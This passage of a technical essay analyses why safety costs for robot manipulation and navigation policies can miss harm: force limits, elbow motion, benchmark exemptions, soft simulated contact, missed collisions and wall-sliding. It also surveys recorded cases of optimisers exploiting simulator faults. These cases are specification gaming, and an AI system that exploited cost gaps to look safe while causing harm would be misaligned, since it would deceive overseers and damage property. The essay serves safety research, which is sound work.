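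The gap depends heavily on the task. The table gives the share of episodes that broke each rule in all four tabletop sets:

| Task set | π0.5, force | π0.5, displacement | GR00T-N1.7, force | GR00T-N1.7, displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1.0% | 23.5% | 2.0% | 25.5% |
| Object | 1.0% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Goal | 23.5% | 9.5% | 16.0% | 18.5% |
| Long | 22.5% | 6.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |

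For π0.5, the pattern reverses in the last two sets, and even more sharply in the kitchen tasks, where 33.7% of its episodes exceeded the force ceiling and only 0.9% broke the displacement rule. Part of that difference arises because the displacement rule applied in only a third of the kitchen episodes, since tasks such as opening a drawer have to move something. A force ceiling therefore catches a good deal of rough behaviour, but it does little to detect whether the robot has moved other objects.

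Moving an object by 5 mm is also much less harmful than breaking it. When Fan and colleagues raised the displacement threshold to 50 mm, the average share of tabletop episodes that broke no rule rose from 78.1% to 84.5%. This increase and their violation counts together imply that in at least three quarters of the episodes with a displacement violation, no bystander object moved more than 5 cm. The centre of the 25 cm bottle would move about 18 cm if it toppled. Most of the recorded displacement violations were therefore nudges, and the displacement rates don't measure how often objects toppled.

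Still, the robot could often have avoided the nudges. In a follow-up with π0.5, Fan and colleagues ran the task in which the bowl sits on a small dish eight times from each of 20 starting layouts. In 19 of them, some successful attempts broke a safety rule and others broke none. Almost all the violations in the follow-up were displacements. The task with the bowl beside the cookie box was harder, and in three of its layouts every successful attempt broke a rule.

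In a small test on a physical arm, a policy called SmolVLA visibly moved or tipped something it was not supposed to touch in 5 of 40 attempts to pick up groceries. Four of those five attempts also failed at the task. The arm had no calibrated force sensing, so the researchers could not compare these events with a force limit.

### Short spikes and lasting changes

Displacement also usually lasts longer than excess force, because a robot rarely puts back an object it has pushed aside. In the kitchen tasks, a typical force violation lasted four control steps, while a displaced bystander object typically stayed out of place for 47. The tabletop tasks described earlier showed much the same contrast.

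When Fan and colleagues counted a force violation only if it lasted at least two steps, 64% of the tabletop violations and 30% of the kitchen ones disappeared. Engineers sometimes smooth a force signal to remove noise, and this result suggests that smoothing could also remove many real impacts. Displacement is easier to detect, because comparing the scene before and after an episode would reveal most objects that had moved, even without a recording of the contact.

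The brief spikes give little warning because the force usually jumps past the limit without rising gradually first. A slow topple develops gradually, but in the object's tilt and position rather than in the force. A cost function that tracked the centre of the bottle would register 5 mm of movement at a tilt of only about 2°, when the robot could still stop and let the bottle settle back.

### A blind spot, not evidence of gaming

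These policies were never trained with a force cost, so we can't tell from their results whether a force limit makes robots push more gently and knock over more objects.

The closest evidence on that question is the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. But their cost function detected nearly all the fallen objects, so the result doesn't show what happens under one that detects only force.

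The three-policy test for gaming could show whether a force limit prevents toppling or shifts the robot from fast knocks to slow pushes. The cost would be a 200-newton ceiling, and the held-out harm measure would be the number of bystander objects toppled. Total toppling would fall if the ceiling only removed fast impacts, but would stay level or rise, even as peak forces dropped, if the policy switched to slow pushes. The switch is mechanically possible, but how often it happens would depend on how much reward the robot loses by going around objects.

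### Would a lower ceiling be enough?

A push of 0.86 newtons at a height of 20 cm is enough to tip the bottle, so even lowering the limit from 200 newtons to 1 newton would not protect it. An emptier bottle of the same shape, weighing 100 g, would tip at 0.17 newtons.

A 1-newton limit would also rule out most useful work. Lifting the full bottle takes about 6 newtons from each finger, and a robot limited to 1 newton per finger could lift nothing heavier than about 82 g. With the impact values used above, even touching the bottle at more than 5 mm per second would exceed the limit.

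The benchmark results are consistent with this even at much higher force limits. With a 100-newton limit, 71% of successful kitchen episodes broke at least one rule, compared with 46% with a 200-newton limit. Fan and colleagues also considered a rule that flags any contact above 0.5 newtons between the arm and the furniture, but they left it out of the safety score because contact-heavy scenes trigger it too often for it to be informative.

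A better version of the reply would set a high force limit for the object in the gripper and a very low one for bystander objects. This would flag the forearm leaning on the bottle. But it would also penalise a robot for carefully moving a jar aside to reach the one behind it, which Rasouli and colleagues regard as a normal and sometimes necessary part of household work. The right limit would also depend on each object's weight, shape and friction, and on where the robot touched it.

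Measuring the result of the contact avoids most of these calculations. This is easy in simulation, because the simulator tracks every object's position, but on a physical robot it is harder than measuring force. Fan and colleagues note that tracking bystander objects requires external equipment such as cameras or markers, while many arms can estimate contact forces from sensors they already have. This is a practical reason to keep a force limit, but it doesn't justify relying on that limit alone.

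Rasouli and colleagues propose judging safety by consequences instead of contact. Their score removes credit if the robot drops or mishandles an object, or leaves an object such as a mug, kettle or bottle tilted more than 30° from its original orientation. A bottle lying on its side would fail that check however gently the robot had pushed it. But the score covers only objects that belong to the task, so knocking over a bottle that was just in the way would not lower it.

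## Which robot parts, objects and situations can a cost leave unwatched?

A cost has to cover contacts involving all the relevant parts of the robot, as well as the objects around it. In the fetching scene, the forearm knocked over the bottle. A cost that measured only gripper contacts, because the gripper does the work, would have missed this even with a force ceiling of zero.

### The elbow can move while the hand stays still

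Specifying a hand's position and orientation takes six numbers, three for each. Many robot arms have seven joints, one more than this requires. People have a similar freedom and can rest a palm flat on a table while swinging the elbow in and out.

The hand's velocity is J × q̇, where q̇ lists the seven joint speeds and J is a matrix with six rows and seven columns. Because J has more columns than rows, some set of joint speeds, not all zero, gives a hand velocity of zero. At those speeds, the arm moves while the hand stays still.

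The movement can be large. Take an idealised arm whose upper arm has length L₁ and whose forearm has length L₂, with a distance d between shoulder and wrist. The elbow can travel around a circle of radius r:

r = √(L₁² − a²), where a = (d² + L₁² − L₂²) / (2d)

If both segments are 40 cm long and the wrist is 64 cm from the shoulder, then a is 32 cm and r is 24 cm. Suppose the shoulder and wrist are level and the elbow is directly above the line between them. Swinging the elbow through 60° moves it 21 cm sideways and 12 cm down. The elbow could knock a jar off a nearby shelf while the gripper holds a cup still.

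A force sensor in the wrist has the same blind spot. Fan and colleagues explain that it can measure the load on a held object, because that load passes through the wrist, but it misses a load on the forearm, which doesn't. To detect a forearm load, the robot has to estimate outside forces from the torques in its joints, then work out where the contact is from the arm's geometry and a model of the scene. An arm without torque sensing would need touch-sensitive skin or sensors in the furniture.

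Many VLAs command a small movement of the hand and leave a lower-level controller to work out the joint movements, so they don't choose where the elbow goes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) presents a software filter that corrects each command from such a policy before the robot carries it out. The filter protects a single ellipsoid around the hand, so the robot's upper arm and elbow still occasionally hit things. According to the paper, protecting the whole arm would require modelling the controller or moving the filter to a lower level.

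The same arrangement would limit how much training with an elbow cost could help, because the policy could lower that cost only by moving the hand differently. It also makes an elbow collision weak evidence of gaming, since the policy did not directly choose the elbow's position.

Experiments with safety filters suggest that it matters to guard the rest of the arm as well as the hand. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) tested a filter that guards several arm links and tracks a moving hazard. In simulation, the filter cut the collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27%. On a physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. These figures include the benefit of tracking, but when Agarwal tested the components separately, guarding the links protected better than guarding the hand alone.

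Zhen, Jo and colleagues (2026) observe in *WBAG* that run-time filters for VLAs typically centre on the hand. Their filter models the whole arm and the shape of any object the robot picks up. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with added obstacles, using a check that covers every eligible object outside the task. Modelling more of the robot prevented a lot of disturbance. The scene stayed safe in 97.38% of episodes, but only 59.38% were both safe and successful, so in 38% the robot avoided harm without finishing its task.

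### Which contacts a benchmark reads

Fan and colleagues give every simulated body a role, such as robot, target object, bystander object or furniture. Their rules then select contacts by role:

| Contact between | Rules that can register harm |
|---|---|
| Robot and furniture | 200 N limit for this pair (kitchen tasks only); 200 N limit on all contacts |
| Target object and furniture | 200 N limit for this pair (kitchen tasks only); 200 N limit on all contacts |
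| Two parts of the arm | no contact allowed |
| Robot and bystander object | 200 N limit on all contacts; 5 mm displacement limit |
| Target object and bystander object | 200 N limit on all contacts; 5 mm displacement limit |
| Two bystander objects | 200 N limit on all contacts; 5 mm displacement limit |

The cost has broad coverage. For example, it counts the elbow as part of the robot, so an elbow that pushes a jar along a shelf breaks the displacement rule. Most gaps come from filters and exemptions applied afterwards.

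The limit on "all contacts" excludes static contacts present at the start, such as a plate resting on a table, because the software filters them out. If the filter drops the contact between plate and table for the whole episode and the robot later presses down on the plate, the benchmark would not measure the force between plate and table, though it would still measure the force between robot and plate.

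Exemptions also turn off some rules during certain tasks. When the task is to open a drawer, only three of the eight rules apply: the general force limit, the torque limit and the ban on contact within the arm. The displacement rule is off, so if the robot's elbow gently tips a bottle off the counter, the harm can go unrecorded. The rule for contact between arm and furniture applied in only 4,950 of the 8,100 kitchen episodes.

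Whole-episode exemptions can also be broader than necessary. When the robot has to turn on a stove and then place a moka pot on it, the displacement rule is off for the whole episode because the stove's knob has to move. Exempting only the knob would have kept the rule in force for everything else.

The rule for a slipping grasp can miss objects that slip. While the gripper is touching an object, the rule requires the object to stay less than 2 cm below its baseline height. The formula appears to define the baseline as the height from which the robot lifted the object. If so, a mug that slips from 20 cm above a table and lands back on the table doesn't break the rule. None of the 18 tabletop policies violated it. In the small physical test described earlier, one of the researchers labelled the videos and found that the object slid in the fingers or fell too early in 6 of the 28 attempts that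 lifted it. The two tests used different tasks and definitions of a slip, so the rates aren't comparable, but the formula alone could explain why the rule recorded no violations.

The slip rule is unavailable in the kitchen tasks. The tilt rule applies only while the robot is gripping the object and has raised it more than 5 cm, and the displacement rule ignores the object because it is the target. Dropping a mug on the floor would therefore count as harm only if a recorded contact exceeded 200 newtons.

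The benchmark also calculates several quantities that it leaves out of the safety score, including the speed and acceleration of the hand and the speed of the target object. Fan and colleagues excluded them because their recordings lack the context needed to judge household risk from speed, such as the distance to people, the load and the stopping distance. Measuring heat damage, actual spills and closeness to people would require new signals. These decisions are reasonable for a benchmark that has to run on existing tasks, but training a policy to satisfy its rules would not teach it to avoid harms that the benchmark does not score.

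### Harm passed on through objects

A robot can also break something it never touches. The project page by Zhang and colleagues describes robots whose policies were trained without the team's cost function. One ran into a pitchfork and dragged it so that the tines shot forward erratically. Another knocked a mailbox off a rack and dragged it around. A third got stuck on the corner of a table, and the collision and vibration disturbed fragile items on the table and on a cabinet. The page labels all three as cost violations, so they are examples of indirect harm, not of harm that the cost missed.

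The simplest case of something a cost can miss is an object the robot is holding. A 30 cm rolling pin, held in the middle, extends 15 cm to each side of the grip. If the robot turns its wrist by 90°, each end sweeps through about 24 cm. A cost based only on the distance from the hand to the nearest glass would stay at zero while the rolling pin hit the glass.

A tray can pass on harm without any collision. Suppose the robot pushes a 1 kg tray carrying the half-kilogram bottle from the previous section. The bottle's base is w = 7 cm wide, and its centre of mass is at a height of c = 12.5 cm. The bottle starts to tip if the tray's acceleration exceeds

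g w / (2c) = 2.7 metres per second squared

With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the bottle would slide only if the tray accelerated at more than 3.9 metres per second squared, so it tips first. A push of 10 newtons on the tray's rim is enough to start tipping it, because about 5.9 newtons overcome the friction under the tray and the other 4.1 accelerate the tray. A brief jerk would only rock the bottle, but it falls over if the tray keeps accelerating.

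A bottle falling over on a tray would be hard to detect with a contact cost, because the robot touches only the tray and the bottle touches only the tray it was already standing on. A displacement rule would raise false alarms, because it measures how far the bottle has moved from its starting position. It would flag a bottle that the robot had carried upright across the room as well as one that had fallen over.

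Listing every dangerous pair quickly becomes impractical, because ten objects on a counter already form 45 pairs. A cost can avoid the list by checking the condition of each object, as the damage plug-in in *OopsieVerse* does, regardless of whether the force came from the robot's elbow, a rolling pin or another bottle. But a check this broad can also count events the robot did not cause. Fan and colleagues found that 17 of their 22,500 episodes broke a rule in the first frame, and 12 of those came from one starting scene that already contained a force above 200 newtons. That share is tiny, but nobody else is present in the simulator. Attribution would be harder in a home, where people and pets also knock things over.

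### Five published costs, read literally

Zhang and colleagues published pseudocode for all five of their costs. The gaps described below come from reading that pseudocode, and nobody has reported a policy exploiting them. The code released under the name PKU-Alignment may handle cases that the pseudocode leaves out.

The corner cost applies when the robot collides with something in a confined space. The algorithm takes all the map points within a set radius of the robot and counts the reachable ones (N) and the unreachable ones (M). It reports a violation if the robot has collided and

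N / M ≤ ε

where ε is a threshold for which the pseudocode gives no value. With 8 reachable points and 32 unreachable ones, the ratio is 0.25, which suggests a tight corner. With 36 reachable points and 4 unreachable ones, the ratio is 9. Unless ε is very high, a collision there costs nothing under this rule. Beside a long straight wall, about half the points are unreachable and the ratio is near 1, so the choice of ε decides whether an ordinary wall counts as a corner.

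The blind-spot cost is meant to catch failures of memory, so it applies only when the robot hits an object that is out of view but appears in its recent observations. It doesn't cover collisions with an object the robot can see as it hits it, or with one it has never seen, such as an object it backs into. A robot that drives into a vase in plain view, with open floor around it, therefore meets neither the blind-spot condition nor, for most values of ε, the corner condition.

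For the fragile-collection cost, the algorithm groups movable objects that stand close together. It reports a violation if the robot is touching an object in a group and that object has changed state. The cost would not cover a vase standing alone if a group must contain at least two objects. It also would not apply if the robot pushed a cart into a cluster of glasses without touching any of the glasses itself.

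The algorithm doesn't check whether anything is fragile, so disturbing a pile of cushions could count as a violation. It also doesn't exempt the object the robot is supposed to pick up, so picking a cup from a group of cups would be a violation. The written definition refers to damage to *other* nearby items, so the real code presumably has such an exemption. The project page also classes the shaken dining table as a fragile-collection violation, although the robot apparently disturbed the items through the table. Both details suggest that the pseudocode simplifies the actual rule.

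The critical-point cost doesn't require the robot to touch the damaged object, so it can detect when a knife falls because the robot bumped the table. The algorithm first gives every object a small push in a random direction, for example 0.2 newtons, and classes an object as unstable if it moves further than a threshold. It then reports a violation if any unstable object has changed state.

The half-kilogram bottle would probably count as stable, because tipping it takes at least 0.69 newtons, even at the top. This cost then stays at zero when the robot knocks the bottle over with a push of 0.86 newtons at a height of 20 cm.

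Two ambiguities in the pseudocode could change that result. It describes the push as an "impulse of 0.2N", but newtons measure force, and impulse is force multiplied by time. An impulse of 0.2 newton-seconds would set the bottle moving at 0.4 metres per second, fast enough to slide it or tip it over. It also doesn't specify whether the test runs before or after the robot acts. If the test runs after, a bottle already lying on its side might roll when pushed and so count as unstable.

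The dangerous-equipment cost covers only objects on a list, such as gas, a handsaw, a grenade and an arrow in the pseudocode. It registers a violation if the robot is touching a listed object that has changed state. The written definition prohibits any interaction with dangerous equipment, but under the algorithm, brushing against a hot stove would not count as a violation if the stove's state didn't change.

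Read literally, these rules together can assign zero cost to a fairly ordinary accident, in which a robot drives into a heavy glass vase while looking straight at it and breaks it. The vase stands alone in the middle of a living room. The space is open, the vase is visible and has nothing next to it, a 0.2-newton push would not move it, and vases are unlikely to be on the equipment list.

### How much did the five costs miss?

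Zhang and colleagues did check whether their five costs were too narrow. For each of the five new rules drawn from GPT-4's review, they measured how many violations the original costs also caught:

| New rule | Share also caught by the original costs |
|---|---|
| Collision with a wall | 100% |
| Improper contact with electrical appliances | 99.50% |
| Stuck in or hitting a doorway | 99.21% |
| Object knocked down | 96.66% |
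| Erratic movement | 95.29% |

They conclude that the original set is representative. The results rule out the most pessimistic reading of the pseudocode for the behaviour they sampled. The original costs could hardly have caught 96.66% of the falls if visible objects in open space had accounted for a large share of them. The 100% score for walls suggests that ε is high enough for a straight wall to count as a corner, because robots often drive into walls they can see and the blind-spot cost would otherwise miss those collisions.

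The five original costs caught 95.29% of the erratic movement, but this figure is harder to interpret. The new rule covers repeated spinning or rocking, even without a collision, while the original costs are triggered only by a collision, a contact or a disturbed object. They could have caught that much erratic movement only if the robot was usually doing something else wrong at about the same time. At least for this rule, coverage seems to measure how often violations occur together, not whether the original costs detect the new kind of harm.

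The same could be true of some fallen objects. If a robot gets stuck in a corner, hits a table repeatedly and shakes a cup onto the floor, the corner cost registers the collisions, so the fall may count as covered too. If a policy learned to stop hitting tables but still knocked cups down in other ways, there would be no table collisions to provide that incidental coverage.

The way GPT-4 reviewed the robot's behaviour may have limited the harms it could find. In the analysis whose instructions the paper prints, GPT-4 read text logs of events already recorded as unsafe, each listing the robot's action, the objects in view and any collision. The instructions described the original five categories of incident but allowed for other kinds. If the new rules came from the same logs, harm that the simulator had not recorded as unsafe was unlikely to lead to a new rule.

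The meaning of the coverage result also depends on which policies were tested, but the paper specifies only that GPT-4 analysed "model rollouts". If those rollouts came from policies that had never trained against the costs, high coverage shows that the costs matched the accidents robots were already having. It doesn't show that the costs would still match the accidents after training, which penalises specifically the accidents that the costs count.

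Coverage could fall after training even if the policy did not game the costs. Suppose the 96.66% figure came from the starting policy, which knocked down an average of 1.333 objects per episode. The original costs would then have missed about 0.045 of those falls per episode. The policy trained with the cost averaged 0.185 falls. If training had removed only falls that the costs caught, the 0.045 missed falls would remain and make up 24% of the total. Coverage would drop to 76%, even though the policy caused no more missed falls than before.

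In the three-policy test, a rise in missed falls per episode would be a better sign of gaming, but the published totals don't separate missed falls from caught ones. The trained policy could have had anywhere from 0 to 0.185 missed falls per episode, so missed falls could have disappeared or, under the same assumption about the starting policy, roughly quadrupled. Even in the worst case, training prevented more falls than it added, because total falls dropped sharply.

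### Situations that training never presents

A cost can also fail to teach a policy about a hazard that never comes up in training. Zhang and colleagues repeated their training in simplified one-room scenes without the five kinds of risky situation, keeping the costs and the rest of the method the same. In the object-finding test, the resulting policy had an average cost of 5.01, compared with 1.854 for the policy trained in the full set of houses. Its success rate was also lower, at 64.5% instead of 86.5%.

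In a separate test covering 81 types of scene that differed from the training houses, including hospitals and shops, the fully trained policy averaged a cost of 1.0, compared with 10.5 for the reward-only policy. But as in a house, if the equipment list omits a hospital hazard, the robot can knock it over without raising the dangerous-equipment cost.

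## How can errors in simulated contact make a harmful movement look safe?

The gaps described so far would exist even in a perfect simulator. Errors in simulation add another, because a simulator can miscalculate the contacts and forces that the cost function uses. A movement that would crack a real glass may produce only a small force in simulation, or no contact at all, so training does not discourage it.

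### Why simulated objects overlap

Solid objects can't occupy the same space, but simulated ones often overlap. This overlap, known as penetration, is partly deliberate. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a technical guide to a simulator many robotics researchers use, defends this soft contact as realistic because all materials deform a little and robots often have soft parts where they touch things. Soft contact is also easier to compute, which matters when training takes millions of simulated steps.

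With soft contact, the force depends on how deep the overlap is, how fast it is growing and how the engineers have set the solver. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model*, which documents another simulator, describes a contact as a spring and not a rigid wall. The solver aims for the acceleration

a = −b × φ̇ − k × φ

where φ is the depth of the overlap and φ̇ is the speed at which it grows. Both b and k come from a time constant T, roughly the time that the overlap takes to disappear. For a spring with just enough damping to prevent a bounce, b is 2/T and k is 1/T².

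The default contact settings can be very soft for a material like glass. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, a guide for a physics engine that can run MuJoCo's solver, contacts without their own stiffness or damping settings get a T of 0.02 seconds, which makes b equal to 100 per second. In the earlier example, an arm hit a bottle at 1 metre per second with an effective mass of 0.25 kg, and the force peaked at 200 newtons with a stiff contact. With the default contact, the peak is only about 0.25 × 100 × 1 = 25 newtons, and the two bodies overlap by about 7 mm.

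Engineers can shorten T to make the contact harder, but the simulator's time step limits how hard it can be. If a contact is too stiff for the time step, the bodies rebound unrealistically. In September 2026, MuJoCo added a new method of advancing the simulation. By default, it replaces such a contact with the stiffest one that the time step can handle without a bounce, though engineers can switch this safeguard off. The replacement keeps the simulation stable, but the contact may be softer than the engineers specified.

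### A hard press that looks gentle

Soft contact can also hide a steady force. Many robot arms follow position commands through a spring-like controller, which pushes harder the further the hand is from the commanded position. Suppose the controller has a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and the policy commands a position 5 mm past the surface of a rigid glass shelf. A real shelf stops the hand at the surface, so the arm presses with 5,000 × 0.005 = 25 newtons.

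In simulation, the contact acts as a second spring. The hand sinks into the shelf until the two springs push equally hard:

force = d × K × k / (K + k)

Here d is the commanded depth, K is the controller's stiffness and k is now the stiffness of the simulated contact, in newtons per metre. If k is 2,000, the force is about 7.1 newtons and the hand sinks 3.6 mm into the glass. With a force ceiling of 20 newtons, the policy satisfies the cost in simulation but exceeds the ceiling on the robot.

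| Simulated contact stiffness | Simulated force | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 N/m | 7.1 N | 3.6 mm |
| 20,000 N/m | 20.0 N | 1.0 mm |
| 100,000 N/m | 23.8 N | 0.2 mm |
| Rigid surface | 25.0 N | none |

The cost stays at zero unless the simulated contact is stiffer than 20,000 newtons per metre.

Training can make this error more harmful if pressing harder makes a task such as wiping more reliable, because the task reward then favours commanding positions further past the surface. At the softest setting in the table, the cost function doesn't penalise these commands until they reach 14 mm past the surface, where the simulated force is 20 newtons. The same command would produce 70 newtons on the real robot.

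These stiffness values are illustrative, and a plain spring model can overstate how far one object sinks into another. MuJoCo takes the applied force into account when it calculates a contact, so an object under a steady push may sink in less than the spring formula suggests.

Errors in simulated friction can also hide harm. If the robot pushes the earlier bottle at a point 20 cm above the table, the bottle tips over when the friction coefficient is 0.4 but slides when it is 0.1. If the real coefficient is 0.4 and the simulator uses 0.1, the simulated bottle would slide safely while the real one would fall. A displacement cost would still register the slide, but a count of toppled bottles in the simulation would be zero.

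### Contacts that fall between time steps

A simulator advances in small time steps, and the simplest way to find collisions is to check whether objects overlap after each step. According to Packt's *continuous collision detection*, from a book on game physics, this method can miss fast-moving objects and is the default in PhysX, NVIDIA's physics engine.

A simulated object can pass through another if it travels further in one time step than their combined thickness. Suppose a robot swings a spatula 2 mm thick, flat side first, at a pane of glass 3 mm thick. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, the spatula can jump across the glass at any speed above 1 metre per second. The simulated glass neither breaks nor moves, so force and displacement costs both stay at zero. A forearm 5 cm thick would have to move faster than 10 metres per second to jump across the glass, so this error mainly affects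 thin tools and thin objects.

Continuous collision detection reduces the problem by checking the path between time steps, but it can still miss collisions. One version in Unity, a game engine, checks only straight-line movement and ignores rotation. In an example from Unity's documentation, a thin stick spins quickly about one end, and the check misses its collision with a ball. A robot that flicks its wrist while holding a long spoon makes a similar movement, so the same check could miss a collision with the spoon.

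An object's thin parts can also be missing from its simulated shape. Some simulators store the shape as a grid of distances to the object's surface. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Collision* states that if the grid is too coarse, very thin parts don't collide with anything. A robot's finger could then pass through the stem of a simulated wine glass without the simulator registering a contact.

When a simulator detects a deep overlap between bodies, it has to push them apart, and a sudden correction can make the simulation unstable. Epic Games' *Physics Settings in the Unreal Engine Project Settings* describes a limit on the separation speed, which improves stability but leaves objects overlapping for longer. A force cost may then register a hard collision as a soft one.

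Averaging the force over time can also hide a brief impact. The stiff 200-newton knock lasts about 4 milliseconds. Its average is 100 newtons over a 5-millisecond step and only 25 over 20 milliseconds. If the cost function instead samples the instantaneous force every 50 milliseconds, it has roughly an 8% chance of catching the knock.

Averaging contact force can be appropriate, because physical sensors do it too. According to MuJoCo, force readings under its new method match those of a real sensor that averages over one time step. The error comes from comparing an averaged force with a limit meant for peak force.

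### Recorded exploits of simulated physics

Optimisers were exploiting errors in simulated physics long before VLAs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from evolutionary algorithms, and Dharna and colleagues added newer ones in August 2026. The table separates exploits that earned reward from the one that lowered a measure of physical harm.

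| Case | Fault in the simulation | What the exploit improved |
|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, hiders | A ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle went through the wall | Reward for staying hidden |
| Hide-and-seek, seekers | Agents could push themselves along while standing on a box | Reward for finding the hiders |
| Soft-bodied robots | Long time steps let the body sink into the ground, and the correction threw it back out | Score for movement |
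| Jumping creatures | Knocking two corners of the body together launched it into the air | Score for jumping |
| Aircraft braking | A force too large for the computer to store became zero | Score for low mechanical stress |

The aircraft case comes closest to a robot satisfying a safety cost while causing harm. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. The algorithm quickly found solutions that got near-perfect scores by creating an enormous, harmful force, which overflowed the computer's number format and was recorded as zero. But the cause was an arithmetic fault, not soft contact, and the algorithm did not use constrained reinforcement learning.

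Examples from robot manipulation are weaker. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw that learned to earn reward by hovering between the camera and an object, so that human judges thought it had grasped the object. The claw exploited the judges' view, not the contact physics.

*Debugging a new RL manipulation environment* (Frizza, 2026) is a blog post about training a simulated arm to lift a cube. The gripper's fingers sank into objects, so Frizza made the contacts much stiffer, but the simulation then sometimes crashed. Recordings showed the gripper squeezing the cube against the robot's base until the cube shot out at high speed. A simpler gripper shape and better friction settings eventually let him restore the default stiffness.

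Frizza was fixing faults that stopped the policy from learning, and he used no safety cost. But his experience shows that engineers can't solve the problem just by raising the stiffness, because very stiff contacts can create sudden, unrealistic forces. None of these cases shows a policy that learned to exploit soft contact to satisfy a force limit.

### Sliding along walls

Some simulators don't calculate contact forces at all. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) stud
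ies what happens in one such simulator, Habitat, when robots bump into walls and furniture. Its benchmark, VLN-SAFE, tests agents that follow written directions through scanned buildings. An agent succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of its goal.

Habitat represents the robot as a cylinder and keeps it on a navigation mesh, a map of the floor area where the cylinder fits. If a forward command would take the robot off the mesh, the usual setting, called sliding, moves it along the edge of the obstacle. The alternative, called blocking, leaves it more or less where it is.

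Pham and colleagues ran six published agents on the same 1,839 episodes under both settings. They counted a collision whenever the mesh shortened a commanded movement:

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6% | 50.5% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
| ETPNav | 56.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| OmniNav | 67.5% | 31.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
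| StreamVLN | 56.0% | 27.7% | 38.5% | 17.6% |
| CMA | 30.2% | 12.1% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1% | 10.4% | 41.5% | 20.9% |

With sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes included contact. Blocking lowered success rates by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. OmniNav had the highest success rate under sliding and the highest share of successes with contact. It lost more than half of its successes when it could no longer slide.

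The first collision in these successful episodes typically came between 32% and 46% of the way through, so contact was not limited to bumps near the goal. On a second set of 1,223 episodes with longer routes, 79.1% of ETP-R1's successes and 78.3% of ETPNav's included contact under sliding.

Many of these runs would apparently have failed without sliding. Depending on the agent, 44% to 91% of the successes with contact became failures under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of the contact-free successes. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed stated whether their robots could slide.

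The collision test matters as much as the simulator setting. Some navigation software infers a collision when the robot receives a forward command but doesn't move. The version in VLN-SAFE counts a collision only if the robot moves less than 0.1 mm. If a robot tries to move 25 cm and meets a wall at 45°, it slides about 18 cm along the wall, so the software records no collision.

With sliding on, this test missed every collision in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes that contained one. For ETP-R1, it would have found contact in 6.4% of successful episodes instead of 41.7%. A cost function built on the same test would assign zero cost to most episodes with collisions, so a policy could satisfy it while scraping along the furniture.

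Pham and colleagues also tested a software guard that uses depth images and the robot's recent movements to veto forward steps likely to cause a collision. With blocking, the guard raised success rates by 6.9 to 29.3 points across five agents. With sliding, it removed 58% to 88% of collision steps across four agents but changed their success rates by less than one point. Task reward alone would therefore strongly discourage a policy from hitting walls under blocking but barely discourage it under sliding, where only a cost that registered the contact could do so.

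These results don't measure damage. A navigation-mesh collision includes no force or speed, and hitting a sofa counts the same as hitting a glass cabinet. Contact with objects missing from the mesh isn't counted. The agents' networks were also frozen throughout, so VLN-SAFE shows that a collision test can miss contact, but not that any agent learned to exploit this in training.

### Is every imperfect simulator exploitable?

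Engineers can disable sliding or stiffen a contact in the simulator, but they can't remove every error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost any remaining error makes the simulator rank some worse policy above a better one.

The paper compares two models of how the world responds to a robot's actions, such as a simulator and reality. The reward function is the same in both. The models are exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

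J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π) < J_real(π′)

where J is a policy's average total reward. This resembles the definition of a hackable pair by Skalse and colleagues, but it compares two worlds instead of two reward functions.

For example, suppose a policy earns more reward for using less force. Policy A presses on the glass shelf with a force of 7.1 newtons in simulation and 25 newtons in reality. Policy B presses on a cushion that the simulator models correctly, with a force of 10 newtons in both. A therefore earns more reward in simulation, even though B is gentler in reality.

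The main theorem applies when the available policies include at least one policy and all the policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. Two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. In the proof, if a small change to a policy raises its score in one model and lowers it in the other, the original and changed policies form an exploitable pair. If no policy has such a change, the two rankings must be the same.

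The result also holds among policies whose scores are close to the best possible, so limiting training to good policies doesn't avoid it. Limiting the robot to a finite list of policies makes unhackable rewards possible but doesn't guarantee safety.

The theorem's assumptions differ considerably from the conditions of a real robot arm. Like the proofs about hackable rewards, the theorem requires a finite number of states and actions. It also counts every reversal, however small, and shows only that one exists, not that training will find it or that the harm will be serious.

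As with hackable rewards, the theorem applies better to a fixed penalty weight than to a cost limit. A simulator can rank two policies in the wrong order even when both stay within the limit in reality, so underestimating the cost of a policy close to the limit is more dangerous.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also gives a condition that rules out large reversals. Let ε be the largest reversal that engineers will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any outcome of a single step. Reversals larger than ε in both models are impossible if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is no longer than

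H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. If ε is 1, the condition then requires δ to be at most about 0.0001.

Contact makes it very hard to keep δ small. Suppose a simulator always places a pushed bottle 1 mm from where the real bottle ends up, and the two positions count as different states. The simulated and real outcomes then never match, so δ is 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon is only two steps. The simulator may still rank policies well in practice, but this guarantee can't be used to show that it does.

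### What successful transfer shows

The best counter-evidence is that policies trained in simulation often work on real robots. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, an older opinion piece, calls this transfer very successful and argues that differences between simulation and reality prevent some of the most exploitative behaviour. A robot that relies on pushing a ramp through a wall will fail at a real wall, and engineers will notice.

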